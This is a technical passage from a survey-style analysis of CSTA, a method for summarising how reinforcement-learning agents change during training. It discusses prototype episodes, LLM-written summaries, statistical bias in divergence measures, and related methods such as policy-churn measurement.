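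This explanation is only partly convincing, because the agent must slow its fall to land safely. In the two episodes examined in detail, the early craft crashed in less than half the time the late craft took to reach the landing region. Both started in the same narrow zone above the pad, so their vertical motion must have been quite different.

This may be partly because CSA treated every episode as a separate stage, including the 250 that came from the same random policy. A cut down the centre could therefore raise the JSD just by separating craft that happened to drift left from those that drifted right, as in the earlier example of an agent that stayed in one half of a room.

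Height would not separate the episodes nearly as well, since every craft starts high and most come down. CSA could therefore have made mostly horizontal cuts even if learning changed the descent just as much. A developer could test this by rerunning CSA with wider provisional windows. If most cuts were still horizontal, the original explanation would be much stronger.

This problem affects the regions more than the windows. When CSTA pools the episodes in a window, drifts to the left and right tend to average out unless the agent favours one side for a long time. The temporary move away from the left may therefore be a real change in behaviour, although the region map that showed it was especially sensitive to left and right.

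### How much the two experiments can show

The experiments show that CSTA can produce a compact summary of a real training run, and that people who know the task can find plausible stories in it. The same α and β worked in both tasks, which suggests that the method doesn't need careful tuning for each one. But two small tasks, with at most eight state variables, are little evidence that it would work more generally.

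Bewley and colleagues also present only one training run for each task. Another maze agent with different random starting weights might learn the walls in a different order or never go back to the corner. The results summarise these particular runs, but they do not show how such agents usually learn or whether CSTA would summarise other runs as clearly. Pooling the logs from several runs before choosing the regions would give every run the same map, so the runs could be compared directly.

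The people who interpreted the graphs had also designed the method and knew both tasks well. People easily find a story in a series of pictures, even when the differences are random. To use the lander's random phase as a simple control, someone could divide its 250 episodes into several windows by hand, draw the graphs, and ask readers who didn't know their origin to describe what the agent had learned. If the readers confidently described progress, the interpretations of the real learning phase would deserve less trust.

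The biggest gap is that the method was not compared with another kind of summary, such as a simple one that divides the maze into a grid of 12 equal rectangles and the training run into ten equal windows. The waves of visits to the corner might be just as visible there, in which case optimising the boundaries would have added little for the reader. The earlier test against random cuts does not rule this out, because it used simulated random walks and judged the cuts by their JSD.

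*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes several more elaborate methods by Dao and colleagues, the earliest from 2018, that summarise training by saving snapshots of states and actions along with their influence on the policy's development. Those snapshots show actual moments from training, whereas CSTA shows how often each kind of move occurred. A useful experiment would give developers both summaries and ask them to find a known fault in an agent's training.

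### Later work

As of October 2026, no other research group appears to have published an application or replication of CSTA, though several papers cite it as related work. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, describe it as a way to analyse and compare several policies through multiple Markov chains. They do not use it because they want to explain a single, fully trained policy. Their method groups states by the variables that matter most to the policy's decision.

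Bekkemoen and Langseth also criticise earlier methods that group states because people often cannot tell what a group represents. CSTA reduces this problem by giving every region explicit limits. However, a reader cannot immediately see from limits on position, speed and angle that a craft is tilting too far to the left, so the lander's regions also needed verbal labels.

Bewley developed the contrastive objective further in his thesis, but work by one of the original researchers is not an independent test.

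Later work has explained the training process with other measures. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) tracks how well a set of learned logical rules matches each of an agent's actions as training proceeds. In one task, the match improved considerably for a loading action but stayed almost constant for movements. CSTA could not make this distinction from its usual log, which contains no actions. Both methods can reveal policy changes after the learning curve has levelled off.

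Bewley and colleagues give a good description for anyone who wants to repeat the two experiments, with annotated pseudocode, the reward functions and the main training settings. They offer their own program only on request.

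## Explaining single episodes and putting the summary into words

A transition graph pools many episodes, so it doesn't show what happened in any single flight or walk through the maze. Bewley and colleagues use the probability tables behind the graphs to examine single episodes. They pick one recorded episode to represent each time window and compare individual episodes, step by step, with every period of training. They also describe the results in words, and language models could partly automate this step.

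### Prototype episodes

The prototype of a window is the episode whose moves have the highest average log probability under that window's conditional table:

prototype of w = argmax over episodes i in w of (1/L_i) Σ_t log P_w(x_{t+1} | x_t)

Here L_i is the number of transitions in episode i, and x_t is the region the agent is in at step t. Dividing by L_i keeps long episodes from scoring worse just because they have more terms.

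In the late table from the earlier two-region example, an agent in A leaves half the time, and an agent in B stays with probability 0.875. We assume the window contains two episodes of four steps each and ignore how they end.

| Path | Probability of each move | Mean log₂ probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, B, B, B | 0.5, 0.875, 0.875, 0.875 | −0.39 |
| A, A, B, A, B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.125, 0.5 | −1.50 |

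The episode that goes to B and stays there is the prototype. The other episode loses three bits on the single move from B back to A.

Bewley and colleagues drew a prototype flight for each of the lander's six windows and found that these flights supported their reading of the transition graphs. This is weak confirmation, because the formula selects the flight that best fits the table the graph is based on.

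The formula also favours predictable episodes over typical ones. An episode that spent all four steps in B would score −0.19, while the long-run average for this agent is −0.63. In the maze, this could make the only failed episode in a window its prototype. Suppose one episode starts in a corner and stays there for all 200 steps, and no other episode in the window enters that corner. The table then gives an agent in the corner a probability of 0.995 of staying and 0.005 of ending the episode, so the stuck episode scores −0.05. A successful episode would probably score lower, because each move into a new region has a fairly low probability. Choosing the episode with the median score as the prototype would avoid this problem.

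Because a prototype is a real recording, it shows details that the regions leave out, such as how fast the craft was falling when it reached the pad. *TripleTree* instead constructs an artificial path. It finds the most probable sequence of regions between two places, then fits a line through them that follows the agent's usual direction of movement. Bewley and Lawry used such paths to show that a trained lander approaching from the right sometimes missed the landing zone and had to shuffle along the ground into position. Users can choose which places to examine with an artificial path, but the agent may never have followed it.

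### Following an episode step by step

The same tables can show which period of training an episode most resembles. Each window starts with the logarithm of its prior weight. After every step, the program adds the log probability that the window's table gives to the observed move:

score of w after t steps = log ρ_w + Σ_{t'<t} log P_w(x_{t'+1} | x_{t'})

The posterior probability of each window is the base of the logarithm raised to the power of that window's score, divided by the sum of these powers over all windows.

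For the path A, B, B, B, B, with equal weights on the early and late stages, the first move raises the probability of the late stage from 0.5 to 0.71. The three moves within B raise it slightly further, to 0.77. A move from A to B gave no information about the stage in the earlier guessing problem, but it is informative here because the conditional table takes as given that the agent is in A.

Bewley and colleagues plot the scores over time after subtracting the score of the window that the episode came from. That window becomes a flat line at zero, and any window above the line fits the episode better up to that point. If a window's table contains no examples of a move, that move's log probability is minus infinity, and the window is ruled out for the rest of the episode.

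They applied this to two lander episodes. The first, from window 1, was a crash on the right-hand side. At step 48, the craft moved from region 6 to region 4, which ruled out windows 3, 4 and 5. Windows 1, 2 and 6 remained possible until the episode ended with the crash at step 66. The craft crashed in region 4, where no episode in window 6 ended, so only windows 1 and 2 were left. Window 1 was more probable, partly because the agent favoured the left in window 2.

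The second episode was a successful landing from window 6. By step 13, a move from region 10 to region 7 had ruled out window 3, the period when the agent briefly stopped approaching from the left. Window 2, a much earlier period of training, was then the most probable match until about step 164, when the craft moved from region 12 to region 5, just above the pad. That move ruled out window 2 and left window 6 as the best match. Until then, the approach had looked like the agent's earlier attempts from the left.

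These examples can't show how accurately the method identifies the window an episode came from. Every move in an episode is counted in its own window's table, so that window can never be eliminated. A fair test would remove the episode from the counts before scoring it. Eliminations can also depend on very little data. A single recorded move from region 6 to region 4 in window 5 would have prevented that window from being eliminated during the crash.

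The calculation also works while an episode is still in progress. A developer could use it to watch for a trained agent returning to an old habit, such as drifting away from the pad. A new episode isn't part of any window's table, so it might contain a move that rules out every window. The developer would then know that the agent had done something new, or at least something not in the log.

### Changing one move in the record

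Bewley and colleagues also carry out what they call a counterfactual review. They take an important move in an episode and ask which other regions would have changed the probabilities of the windows if the agent had moved there instead. They keep everything before the move and replace P_w(x'|x), the probability of the observed move, with P_w(y|x) for each alternative region y.

In the two-region example, moving from A to B gave the late stage a probability of 0.71. If the agent had stayed in A, that probability would have been 0.38, and the early stage would have been the better match.

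For the crash, they reviewed the move from region 8 to region 6, just before the move that eliminated three windows. If the craft had gone to region 10 or 11, both on the left, or if the episode had ended in region 8, the probability of window 1 would have dropped to zero. For the landing, they replaced the final move into region 5 with a move to region 11, where the craft hovers. The episode would then have remained a good match for window 2, and window 6 would have been eliminated. They conclude that touching down rather than continuing to hover distinguishes the two periods at this point in the flight.

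The review covers only how the episode would be classified. It does not predict what the agent would have done after reaching region 11 or whether the craft would still have landed. It also can't show that the agent could have reached region 11 from its exact position at that moment, because the table pools moves from everywhere in region 12. Answering those questions would require running the policy again in the simulator.

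In other methods, "counterfactual" refers to claims about behaviour. *TripleTree* can show how a vehicle's speed or position would have to change for a different action to be predicted. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five language-model agents answer a user's questions about a policy. The system can construct alternative scenarios from a verbal description of different behaviour or from a new rule-based policy. A user would need this kind of tool to find out what would have happened if the lander had hovered.

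### From region boundaries to sentences

The limits of a region already form a rule. For example, a lander region might cover horizontal positions between −0.2 and 0 and heights below 0.1. Such rules are exact but hard to remember for 12 regions, so Bewley and colleagues gave the regions short labels in a "semantic key". The two landing regions, 2 and 5, are both labelled "low and central".

Once there are labels, a large change in probability can be described in a sentence. For the maze, it might read, "As training went on, the agent increasingly left the junction at the upper wall by turning past the wall into region 4." The counts show that a growing share of moves out of region 6, the junction, went to region 4. The words "junction" and "turning past the wall" come from a person who compared the regions with a map.

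| Part of the summary | In the 2022 experiments | A possible automatic method |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of regions and windows | Calculated | Already automatic |
| Prototypes and posterior scores | Calculated | Already automatic |
| Labels for regions | Written by the researchers | A list of words for ranges of each variable |
| Changes worth describing | Selected by the researchers | A ranking of changes by size |
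| Sentences | Written by the researchers | Templates or a language model |

*TripleTree* shows that templates can put explanations of an agent's behaviour into words. Bewley and Lawry tested the method on a simulated vehicle whose state consisted of its position and speed. In one generated sentence, the vehicle accelerates because its position is between 1.1 and 1.32 and its speed is between 0.021 and 0.045. In another, the acceleration changed direction because the position had reached 1.48. Bewley and Lawry suggest joining sentences about successive changes with "then" to describe an episode. A similar template could describe changes from one window to the next.

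The ranking needs more care because joint and conditional probabilities can produce different summaries. In the two-region example, the joint distribution changes most for moves within B, which rose from 40 to 70 per cent of the total, and moves within A, which fell from 40 to 10 per cent. A program that ranked these changes would report that the agent spent more time in B. The conditional distribution changes most in the chance of leaving A, which rose from 0.2 to 0.5, so a program that ranked those changes would report that the agent left A more readily. Both reports are true, but the first leaves out the change in what the agent does in A. The program should therefore give the conditional probability along with the number of times the agent was in the region.

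Labels can also mislead. "Low and central" leaves out speed, so a reader may imagine a gentle descent when the region also includes fast ones. Printing each region's exact limits beside its label would let the reader check.

### Summaries written by language models

A language model can also write a summary directly from the episodes, without regions or tables. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) tried this on seven agents in small grid worlds, with tasks such as unlocking a door and avoiding moving obstacles. For each agent, a program recorded 50 episodes and described in words what the agent could see and what it did at every step. GPT-4 Turbo then turned these descriptions into a summary of the agent's habits.

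The model's summaries of the same episodes varied, so the researchers generated ten and measured how close each was in meaning to the average. They used the fifth closest because summaries nearer the average tended to be too general, and those further away included details that applied only to particular situations.

Six graduate students who researched reinforcement learning helped check the accuracy of the model's summaries. Three students watched about two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counting as half, the model's summaries covered 81 per cent of the students' points on average, and the students accepted 82 per cent of the model's points. Some of the points they rejected may have been true, since they saw only a short video and the model had 50 episodes. But all three students rejected a claim that one agent frequently checked for walls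 in its path and on nearby tiles.

Numerical claims are easier to check. The model's summary of one agent gave an average episode length of 15 to 25 steps, and the measured average over 500 episodes was 20.25.

Admoni and colleagues also tested the summaries on 192 people, using three of the agents. About three-quarters preferred the text to a video of selected highlights. In a separate task, participants received either the text or the highlights video and picked the matching agent from three short videos. Those given the text did not do significantly better or worse on any of the three questions, although they were more confident on one. People may therefore like a written summary more, and feel surer of their answers, without understanding the agent better than they would from a video.

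One participant liked the text because it explained why an agent turned at seemingly random corners. But a language model can easily mislead here by giving a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the agent's decision. Admoni (2026) warns in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, a summary of her doctoral research, that fluent text can create a false sense of understanding, and that the more abstract a summary becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it matches the agent's behaviour. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, who evaluated explanations of this kind, likewise require them to be faithful to the agent's behaviour and consistent with how its environment works.

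*From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) extends SySLLM to longer and more complex tasks. This later version summarises the record in stages and combines several drafts into a consensus. This should remove claims that appear in only one draft, but it would not remove a mistake that the model makes every time.

SySLLM describes a trained agent at a single point in time. To describe learning, a developer could run it on episodes from two time windows and compare the texts. However, the language model's drafts differ even for the same episodes, so some differences between the texts would not reflect a change in the agent. The developer would need to generate several drafts for each window and trust only the differences that recur.

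It may be safer to give the language model CSTA's tables and require it to cite the relevant probabilities in every sentence. A program could then compare each number with the tables and reject any invented ones. A person would still have to check the interpretation, but would know which numbers it was based on.

### What people infer from watching an agent learn

Even an accurate summary can mislead if readers add their own assumptions. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn?*, studied what people infer when they watch an agent learn without any explanation. Nine participants watched videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling into holes, and said aloud what they thought was happening. The researchers separated their comments into 264 statements and found four common themes:

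- the agent's goals, such as reaching the exit quickly (23 mentions)
- its knowledge, such as remembering which tiles were dangerous (36)
- its way of making decisions, such as trying moves at random or following a system (50)
- its way of learning, such as linking actions to states (18)

Participants often described the agent as if it were a person. Some thought it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward did not include safety. The study design may have encouraged this, since one question asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and the videos showed a human-like character.

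The follow-up study replaced the character with robots and dropped the word "brain". Thirty-four people watched clips of a cleaning robot learning to cross a room and a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine across a table, taken from the early, middle and late parts of each training run. Their 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements, which the researchers sorted into four groups within each theme. Some people still attributed reasoning and planning to the robots.

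The participants judged progress well. They thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm overtook it later, which matched the robots' actual rewards. Statements that a robot lacked knowledge, or was trying to learn about its surroundings, had almost disappeared by the last clips. The study is weaker evidence that people naturally think in terms of the four themes, because the questionnaire asked about each of them directly and one researcher did most of the sorting.

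The results suggest how readers might misuse a summary of training. If they read that an agent now turns past a wall, many will assume that it knows where the wall is and plans a route around it. CSTA's log contains only movements, so it cannot confirm either assumption. Sentences that describe only movements, such as "the agent now usually goes from region 6 to region 4", encourage this kind of guess less than sentences about what the agent wants or understands.

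In the first study, participants who watched the training run in short clips made about three times as many statements as those who watched it in full. This is encouraging for CSTA because dividing training into periods may help people notice more. However, the groups were very small, and the additional statements were not necessarily accurate. Hilpert and colleagues also divided each run into three equal parts, so the result does not show whether carefully chosen boundaries would help further.

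Bewley and colleagues did not test their summaries on users, and Bewley's thesis still listed thorough user evaluation as future work. The matching task from the SySLLM study could be adapted to test them. Participants would see the transition graph for one window and choose which of three clips came from the same period of training. Other groups could instead see a prototype episode, a written summary, or a graph based on equal regions and equal time windows. Comparing the groups' scores would show which display helped people most and whether choosing the boundaries by divergence made any difference.

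## Sampling noise and what the compressed model can hide

CSTA's tables can differ by chance or for reasons unrelated to learning, and either can mislead even a careful reader. Some of these errors are predictable enough to calculate.

### Why the measured divergence is too high

Suppose someone flips a fair coin ten times in the morning and gets six heads, then flips it ten times in the afternoon and gets four. The coin hasn't changed, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two sets of results is 0.029 bits. Swapping the two results would give the same value. The JSD is zero only if both sets contain the same number of heads, which happens about 18 per cent of the time, and it is positive otherwise. Chance differences therefore never cancel out, and the measured JSD is too high on average.

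This is why, as noted earlier, cutting an agent's log produces a small average gain even if its behaviour never changed.

Researchers who divide DNA into segments worked out the size of the error. Grosse and colleagues derived approximations for the mean, variance and distribution of the JSD in random sequences with no real change, and Osán and colleagues give the resulting formula for significance. For an agent, let k be the number of stages, c the number of kinds of move that occur, and N the total number of transitions. If every stage has the same true distribution, the transitions are independent, and the weights are proportional to the counts, then

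2N × JSD ≈ a chi-squared variable with (k − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom

The JSD here is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). A chi-squared variable is a sum of squared standard normal variables, one for each degree of freedom, and its mean equals the number of degrees of freedom. The average JSD due to chance is therefore

(k − 1)(c − 1) / 2N

In *DNA Segmentation as A Model Selection Process*, Li explains the result using the increase in log-likelihood from fitting separate tables, which is N × JSD. When the extra tables are unnecessary, twice this increase follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each extra probability fitted. A table with c kinds of move has c − 1 free probabilities, because all c must add up to one, so using k tables instead of one adds (k − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom.

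The earlier two-region example had two stages, four kinds of move and 200 transitions, which gives three degrees of freedom. If behaviour were identical in both stages, the JSD would average 0.0075 nats, or 0.011 bits. The measured value was 0.099 bits, and if the transitions were independent, identical behaviour would produce a value that high only about once in 220,000 trials.

### Two estimates for the maze

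Bewley and colleagues do not estimate this error for their experiments, so the figures below are rough calculations from the formula. These calculations are based on the assumptions that the maze log contains 100,000 transitions, an average of 133 per episode, and that only 60 of the 156 possible moves between regions occur, since the marker cannot jump between distant regions.

For a cut in time at a fixed episode, k is 2 and the average gain due to chance is 59/200,000, or about 0.0003 nats. The penalty β was 0.01, about 34 times as large. The estimate is the same for later cuts if the same kinds of move occur, because a smaller window gives noisier tables but the gain also shrinks with the window's share of the data, which cancels the effect of the noise.

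Sampling noise comes much closer to the penalty for cuts in the state space, because each of the 750 episodes was a separate stage. If a cut creates ten new kinds of move, chance adds an average of 749 × 10/200,000, or about 0.037 nats. The penalty α was 0.05, so a real difference of only 0.013 nats would justify the cut.

According to the formula, this gain has a standard deviation of only 0.0006 nats, so it acts as a nearly constant bonus for every cut that creates ten new kinds of move. Cuts that create more get a larger bonus, so CSA may favour cuts through regions with many neighbours.

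Ten new kinds of move is probably too many for an average cut. If 11 cuts produced 60 kinds, each added about five, for a bonus of 0.02 nats. Later cuts tend to add more because there are more neighbouring regions, and the real gains from these cuts are usually smaller. Chance is therefore most likely to affect when CSA stops, so the exact number of regions it found, 12, doesn't mean much. Chance is a less likely explanation for the cuts along the walls. Thresholds just above or below a wall would create about as many new kinds of move and so get a similar bonus, but the JSD peaked sharply at the wall itself.

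Bewley and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithms. If they measured the JSD in bits, the chance gain would be 0.054, which is more than α, and CSA could accept such a cut even if there were no real difference. One of their derivations uses 1/y as the derivative of log y, which is correct only for natural logarithms. This suggests that they used nats, but does not establish what their program used.

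Grouping the episodes before making the state cuts would nearly remove the problem. With 30 provisional windows of 25 episodes each, the same calculation gives 29 × 10/200,000, or about 0.0015 nats.

### Where the formula fails

The chi-squared approximation needs a reasonable number of observations of each kind of move. Cheong and colleagues made their DNA segments long enough for each transition to have a count of at least 20 to 30. An episode in the maze averages about two observations for each of the 60 kinds of move. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, a move expected once per episode adds about 15 per cent more to the chance divergence than the formula gives, while a move expected once in ten episodes adds only about half of what the formula gives. The estimate of 0.037 nats could therefore be well above the true figure if most of the new moves are rare.

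An agent's transitions are not independent, which has the opposite effect and may be more serious. *Compositional Structure of the Genome* (Bernaola-Galván, Carpena and colleagues, 2023) describes the same difficulty with DNA. The usual test compares a sequence with one whose letters are independent. Correlated sequences vary much more along their length, so the test may find segments that arise from the correlations alone. For these sequences, Bernaola-Galván and colleagues base the comparison on fractional Gaussian noise, a random process with long-range correlations, instead of independent letters.

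In the maze, correlation between transitions could eliminate the safety margin for cuts in time. If each of the 750 episodes carried only as much information as four independent transitions, N would effectively be 3,000, and the average chance gain would be about 0.01 nats, the same as β. That assumption is not extreme for an agent that spends entire episodes stuck in a corner. CSTA made no cuts in the lander's random phase, which is somewhat reassuring, but the maze experiment had no such phase.

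The formula also applies to a cut chosen in advance, whereas CSTA tests many cuts and keeps the one with the highest JSD. There is always such a cut, even when the data contain no real change. In Ré and Azad's DNA test, the peak for single-letter frequencies was on average 4,072 letters from the join between *E. coli* and its close relative *S. enterica*, not much better than a random guess. A peak is much more informative when the change is large. Osán and colleagues generated 500 sequences of 1,000 zeros and ones, in which the probability of a one jumped from 0.2 to 0.8 halfway through. The average divergence clearly peaked at the change.

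Li allows for the choice of cut by counting its position as an extra fitted parameter, which gives four degrees of freedom instead of three for DNA's four letters. A more cautious method multiplies the probability of a chance result by the number of cuts tested. In the two-region example, this corrected probability would still be below 0.001 after a search of all 199 positions between the 200 transitions.

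Noise can also shift the estimated position of a real boundary. Cheong and colleagues show that moving the cut past one transition changes the log-likelihood by the logarithm of the ratio between that transition's probabilities on the two sides. In the two-region example, moving the cut past the true boundary into the late stage lowers the log-likelihood by an average of 0.365 bits per transition, but a single move from A to A raises it by 2 bits. One such move can therefore offset the average decline over five or six transitions. An error of that size would not matter in CSTA, whose time boundaries fall between whole episodes, but correlated transitions could make the error much larger.

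A minimum such as β is useful even when every boundary is statistically sound, because significance alone would not produce a short summary. Li considers conventional significance levels arbitrary and uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which requires 2N × JSD to exceed the number of extra parameters multiplied by the natural logarithm of N. For the maze, that would be a gain of about 0.0035 nats, so a β of 0.01 is about three times as strict. Li used this rule to divide a gene-rich stretch of 3.7 million letters on human chromosome 6 into 1,260 domains, although biologists recognise four main ones. The three borders between these four were the strongest cuts.

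### Starting positions and shuffled episodes

When each episode is a separate stage, CSA does not use the order of the episodes. The JSD is the same in any order, so CSA would find the same 12 regions if the maze's 750 episodes were shuffled. The regions show where episodes differed from one another, for whatever reason. Only the second stage of CSTA tests whether those differences are related to training time.

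Episodes can differ because they start in different places, as they did in the maze. This can separate episodes even when the policy never changes, but wider provisional windows reduce the effect.

The reduction is easy to estimate for the earlier agent that stays in the left or right half of a room, because each episode counts as a single draw with two outcomes. With windows of b episodes, chance alone produces an average divergence of about 1/(2b) nats. Windows of ten episodes reduce this to 0.05, the value of α in the experiments, and windows of 25 to 0.02. Random starting positions are therefore a reason to use fewer provisional windows than Bewley and colleagues recommend, even when there is plenty of data.

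A developer can test the cuts in time by shuffling the episodes:

1. Keep the regions fixed and record the largest gain from any single cut in the real training history.
2. Put the episodes in a random order, without changing anything inside them, and record the largest gain again.
3. Repeat the second step 999 times and count how many shuffled gains are at least as large as the real one.

If four of the 999 shuffled histories give a value at least as large as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The test needs no chi-squared formula. Each shuffled history has the same correlations within episodes, starting positions and number of possible cuts as the real history, so the test allows for all three.

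Keeping the regions fixed is fair if CSA treated each episode as a stage, since it would have chosen the same regions for every shuffled history. If the provisional windows contained several episodes, the regions depend on the order of the episodes, so the developer should rerun CSA after each shuffle. For later cuts in time, the developer should shuffle only the episodes inside the window being cut.

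A learning agent's policy changes after almost every episode, so the size of the change in its behaviour is more informative than the fact that it changed. Subtracting the average shuffled gain from the real gain gives a rough estimate of how much of the divergence is related to training time. The test would also detect a schedule in the starting positions, so the result needs care if, for example, a developer began training close to the goal and gradually moved the start further away.

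### When a region has a memory

Even with unlimited data, a table of moves between regions can describe an agent incorrectly. Suppose an agent cycles through three cells in the order a, b, c, and a summary merges a and b into region X and leaves c as region Y.

Half of the moves that start in X stay in X and half go to Y, so the conditional table gives the agent a 0.5 chance of leaving X on every step. By the table, half of all visits to X should last one step, a quarter two steps, and the rest longer. In reality, every visit lasts exactly two steps. The next region depends on whether the agent is in a or b, which the table does not record.

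A partition is lumpable if the merged regions still form a Markov chain wherever the process starts. This requires every state within a region to have the same total probability of moving to each of the other regions. In the example, the probability of moving to Y is 0 from a and 1 from b, so the partition is not lumpable.

The maze's regions almost certainly fail this test as well. The marker moves at most 0.25 units in each direction per step, so it needs at least eight steps to cross a region two units wide. An agent that has just entered on one side cannot leave by the opposite side at the next step, but the table gives it the same chance of doing so as an agent about to cross that opposite boundary.

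This limits what a developer can calculate from the tables. Bewley and colleagues suggest using established methods to study the merged chain's convergence, stability and cycles, while remembering that the chain is a compressed model estimated from limited data. In the three-cell example, the merged chain correctly predicts that the agent spends two-thirds of its time in X, but it has no fixed cycle, even though the real agent repeats the same three steps forever.

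Merging can also hide a change completely. Suppose the agent later starts to wander. From either a or b, it moves to c half the time and otherwise stays within those two cells. From c, it still always returns to a or b. The tables for the two stages are identical, so the JSD is zero even though the agent's strict patrol has become irregular.

A developer can detect this problem by comparing the actual lengths of visits with those the table predicts. They could also use a table that also takes the previous region into account, which would describe the three-cell patrol perfectly. Cheong and colleagues use the BIC to decide how many earlier letters their DNA model should use. But for 12 regions, adding the previous region increases the number of free probabilities from 132 to 1,584, leaving out endings.

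### Changes that begin outside the region

An exit chart can change even when the agent's policy inside the region stays the same. Suppose a region has a left exit and a right exit. An agent leaves by the left exit 90 per cent of the time if it enters near that exit, and 20 per cent of the time if it enters near the right one. Early in training, 80 per cent of entries are near the left exit, and later 20 per cent are. The share of departures through the left exit then falls from 76 to 34 per cent because the agent has learned to behave differently before it reaches the region.

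The same effect could explain part of the shift towards region 4 in the maze's exit chart for region 6. The agent may have learned to turn past the upper wall, but it may also have started entering region 6 at a point where the turn was easier. Splitting the exit chart by the region the agent came from would help distinguish these explanations. If the share of moves to region 4 rose for every route into region 6, a learned turn would be more convincing. A better test would start the agent at the same positions in region 6 under an early and a late policy and compare where it goes.

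The chain rule, which separates visitation from next moves, does not solve this problem. It treats everything inside a region as one state, so it would count the shift from the left exit to the right exit as a change in next moves.

### Exploration and changes in the environment

During training, agents try actions that do not seem best in order to discover better ones. Bewley and colleagues list this random exploration among the features of reinforcement learning that make causes hard to separate. A training log records both these exploratory actions and the ones the agent prefers.

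Many agents explore by choosing a completely random action some fraction of the time, and developers often reduce that fraction during training. Suppose the earlier agent at the gap in the wall prefers throughout training to push right, which works nine times in ten. If half its choices are random, it pushes right 75 per cent of the time and gets through with probability 0.675. If only a tenth are random, it pushes right 95 per cent of the time and gets through with probability 0.855. CSTA could place a boundary between these periods even though the agent's preference never changed.

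The two agents in the CSTA experiments did not follow such a schedule. Bewley and colleagues set the strength of soft actor-critic's reward for varied actions to 0.2 in both tasks. The agents' actions could still become less random during training, because an agent has less reason to vary its actions once it finds that some are much better than others. Some of the trend towards goal-directed movement in the maze might therefore come from less randomness as well as better choices.

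A change in the environment can look the same as a change in policy. If the floor near the gap becomes slippery, pushing right might succeed only six times in ten. An agent that pushes right 90 per cent of the time would then get through with probability 0.54 instead of 0.81. From the log, it would appear to have partly forgotten how to pass the gap. CSTA cannot distinguish the two kinds of change, because its log contains only the resulting moves.

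This matters whenever a developer makes the task harder in stages, updates the simulator or trains several agents together, where each agent is part of the others' environment. To check, the developer could save one policy and run it again at intervals during training. If its table changes by more than chance would explain, the environment has changed.

Separate evaluation runs can remove several of these problems. In the maze, a developer could save the policy every 25 episodes, giving 30 policies, and run each one 50 times without exploration from the same list of 50 starting positions. This would take 1,500 episodes, twice as many as the training run, but exploration and starting positions would no longer differ between stages. Training logs are still the right source for questions about what happened during training, such as how often a real robot hit a wall while exploring.

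### Testing a summary on new data

A summary should also describe episodes that CSTA did not use to create it. A developer could choose the regions and windows from the odd-numbered episodes, then test them on the even-numbered ones. For each new transition in window w, the score is

log [J_w(x,x') / M(x,x')]

where J_w is the window's joint distribution and M is the mixture of all windows, both estimated from the odd-numbered episodes. The average score measures how much the tables help someone guess which window a new transition came from. If the tables were exactly right, it would equal the JSD. If the windows differ only by chance, it will usually be below zero, because the tables contain errors that do not repeat in the new data. A move that never occurred in the window's original data would score minus infinity, so the developer needs to add a small amount to every count first.

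This test is impossible when each episode is a separate stage, because there is no second episode from the same policy. Evaluation runs solve this, since each saved policy can produce as many episodes as the developer needs.

The penalties are also worth varying. A larger α removes the later cuts in the state space, which can affect where the time boundaries fall. If the maze's first time boundary stayed close to episode 397 with both eight and 16 regions, it would be unlikely to depend on the details of the map. Raising β would show which boundaries remain when CSTA requires a larger difference, though, as explained earlier, a boundary that appears early is not always the strongest.

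Finally, the developer can train several agents with different random seeds, the numbers that determine their starting weights and random choices. If only one agent in five returns to the bottom-left corner, the return is probably due to chance in that run. If all five do, the task or the learning algorithm is more likely to be the cause. But all five runs could also share an exploration schedule or a change in the environment, so the developer still needs evaluation runs even when the seeds agree.

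## Other ways to measure change during training

CSTA compares an agent's moves between regions. Other methods compare the actions the agent would choose, the distribution of states and actions its policy produces, or simpler statistics of its behaviour. These measures need different kinds of access to the agent, and one can show a change when another shows none.

### Comparing the agent's choices

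The most direct approach is to compare the policy before and after an update. Kalra, Singh and Jose (2024), in *RLInspect*, present a visual tool that does this for agents with a fixed list of actions. The user picks a set of states in advance. For each state s, the program converts the agent's estimates q(s,a) of the future reward from each action into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp q(s,a) / Σ_b exp q(s,b)

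It then calculates the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the probabilities before and after the update and averages the result over the chosen states. With natural logarithms, the maximum JSD is ln 2, or about 0.693.

Kalra and colleagues tried the tool on an agent that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. From about episode 650, the divergence between successive policies rose, the agent's preferences among actions weakened, and its rewards became more erratic. An average over preset states can therefore show when a policy becomes unstable.

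However, the probabilities in the formula may differ from the agent's behaviour, because many agents of this kind take the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates for left and right change from 10.0 and 10.1 to 10.1 and 10.0, the agent goes left instead of right, but the JSD is only about 0.001. If they instead change from 10 and 11 to 10 and 20, the agent still goes right, but the JSD is about 0.10.

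Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured changes in the preferred action itself. For each state, they calculated how much probability moves from some actions to others:

W(π,π'|s) = ½ Σ_a |π(a|s) − π'(a|s)|

If the agent always takes its preferred action, W is 1 when that action changes and 0 otherwise. The average of W over many states is the fraction in which the preferred action changed. The researchers took these states from the agent's stored experience.

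The researchers found that in DQN, a standard algorithm for learning Atari games, a single update changed the preferred action in about 10 per cent of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates such a change would take, the median answer was 1,000. At this rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in an average state.

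Much of this churn does not improve the agent. Even late in training, when performance had levelled off, about 5 per cent of preferred actions changed with each update. But churn can help the agent explore. In many games, agents learned well without any deliberately random actions after the first 2 per cent of training. When Schaul and colleagues also made the agent act on an older copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, performance collapsed in most games.

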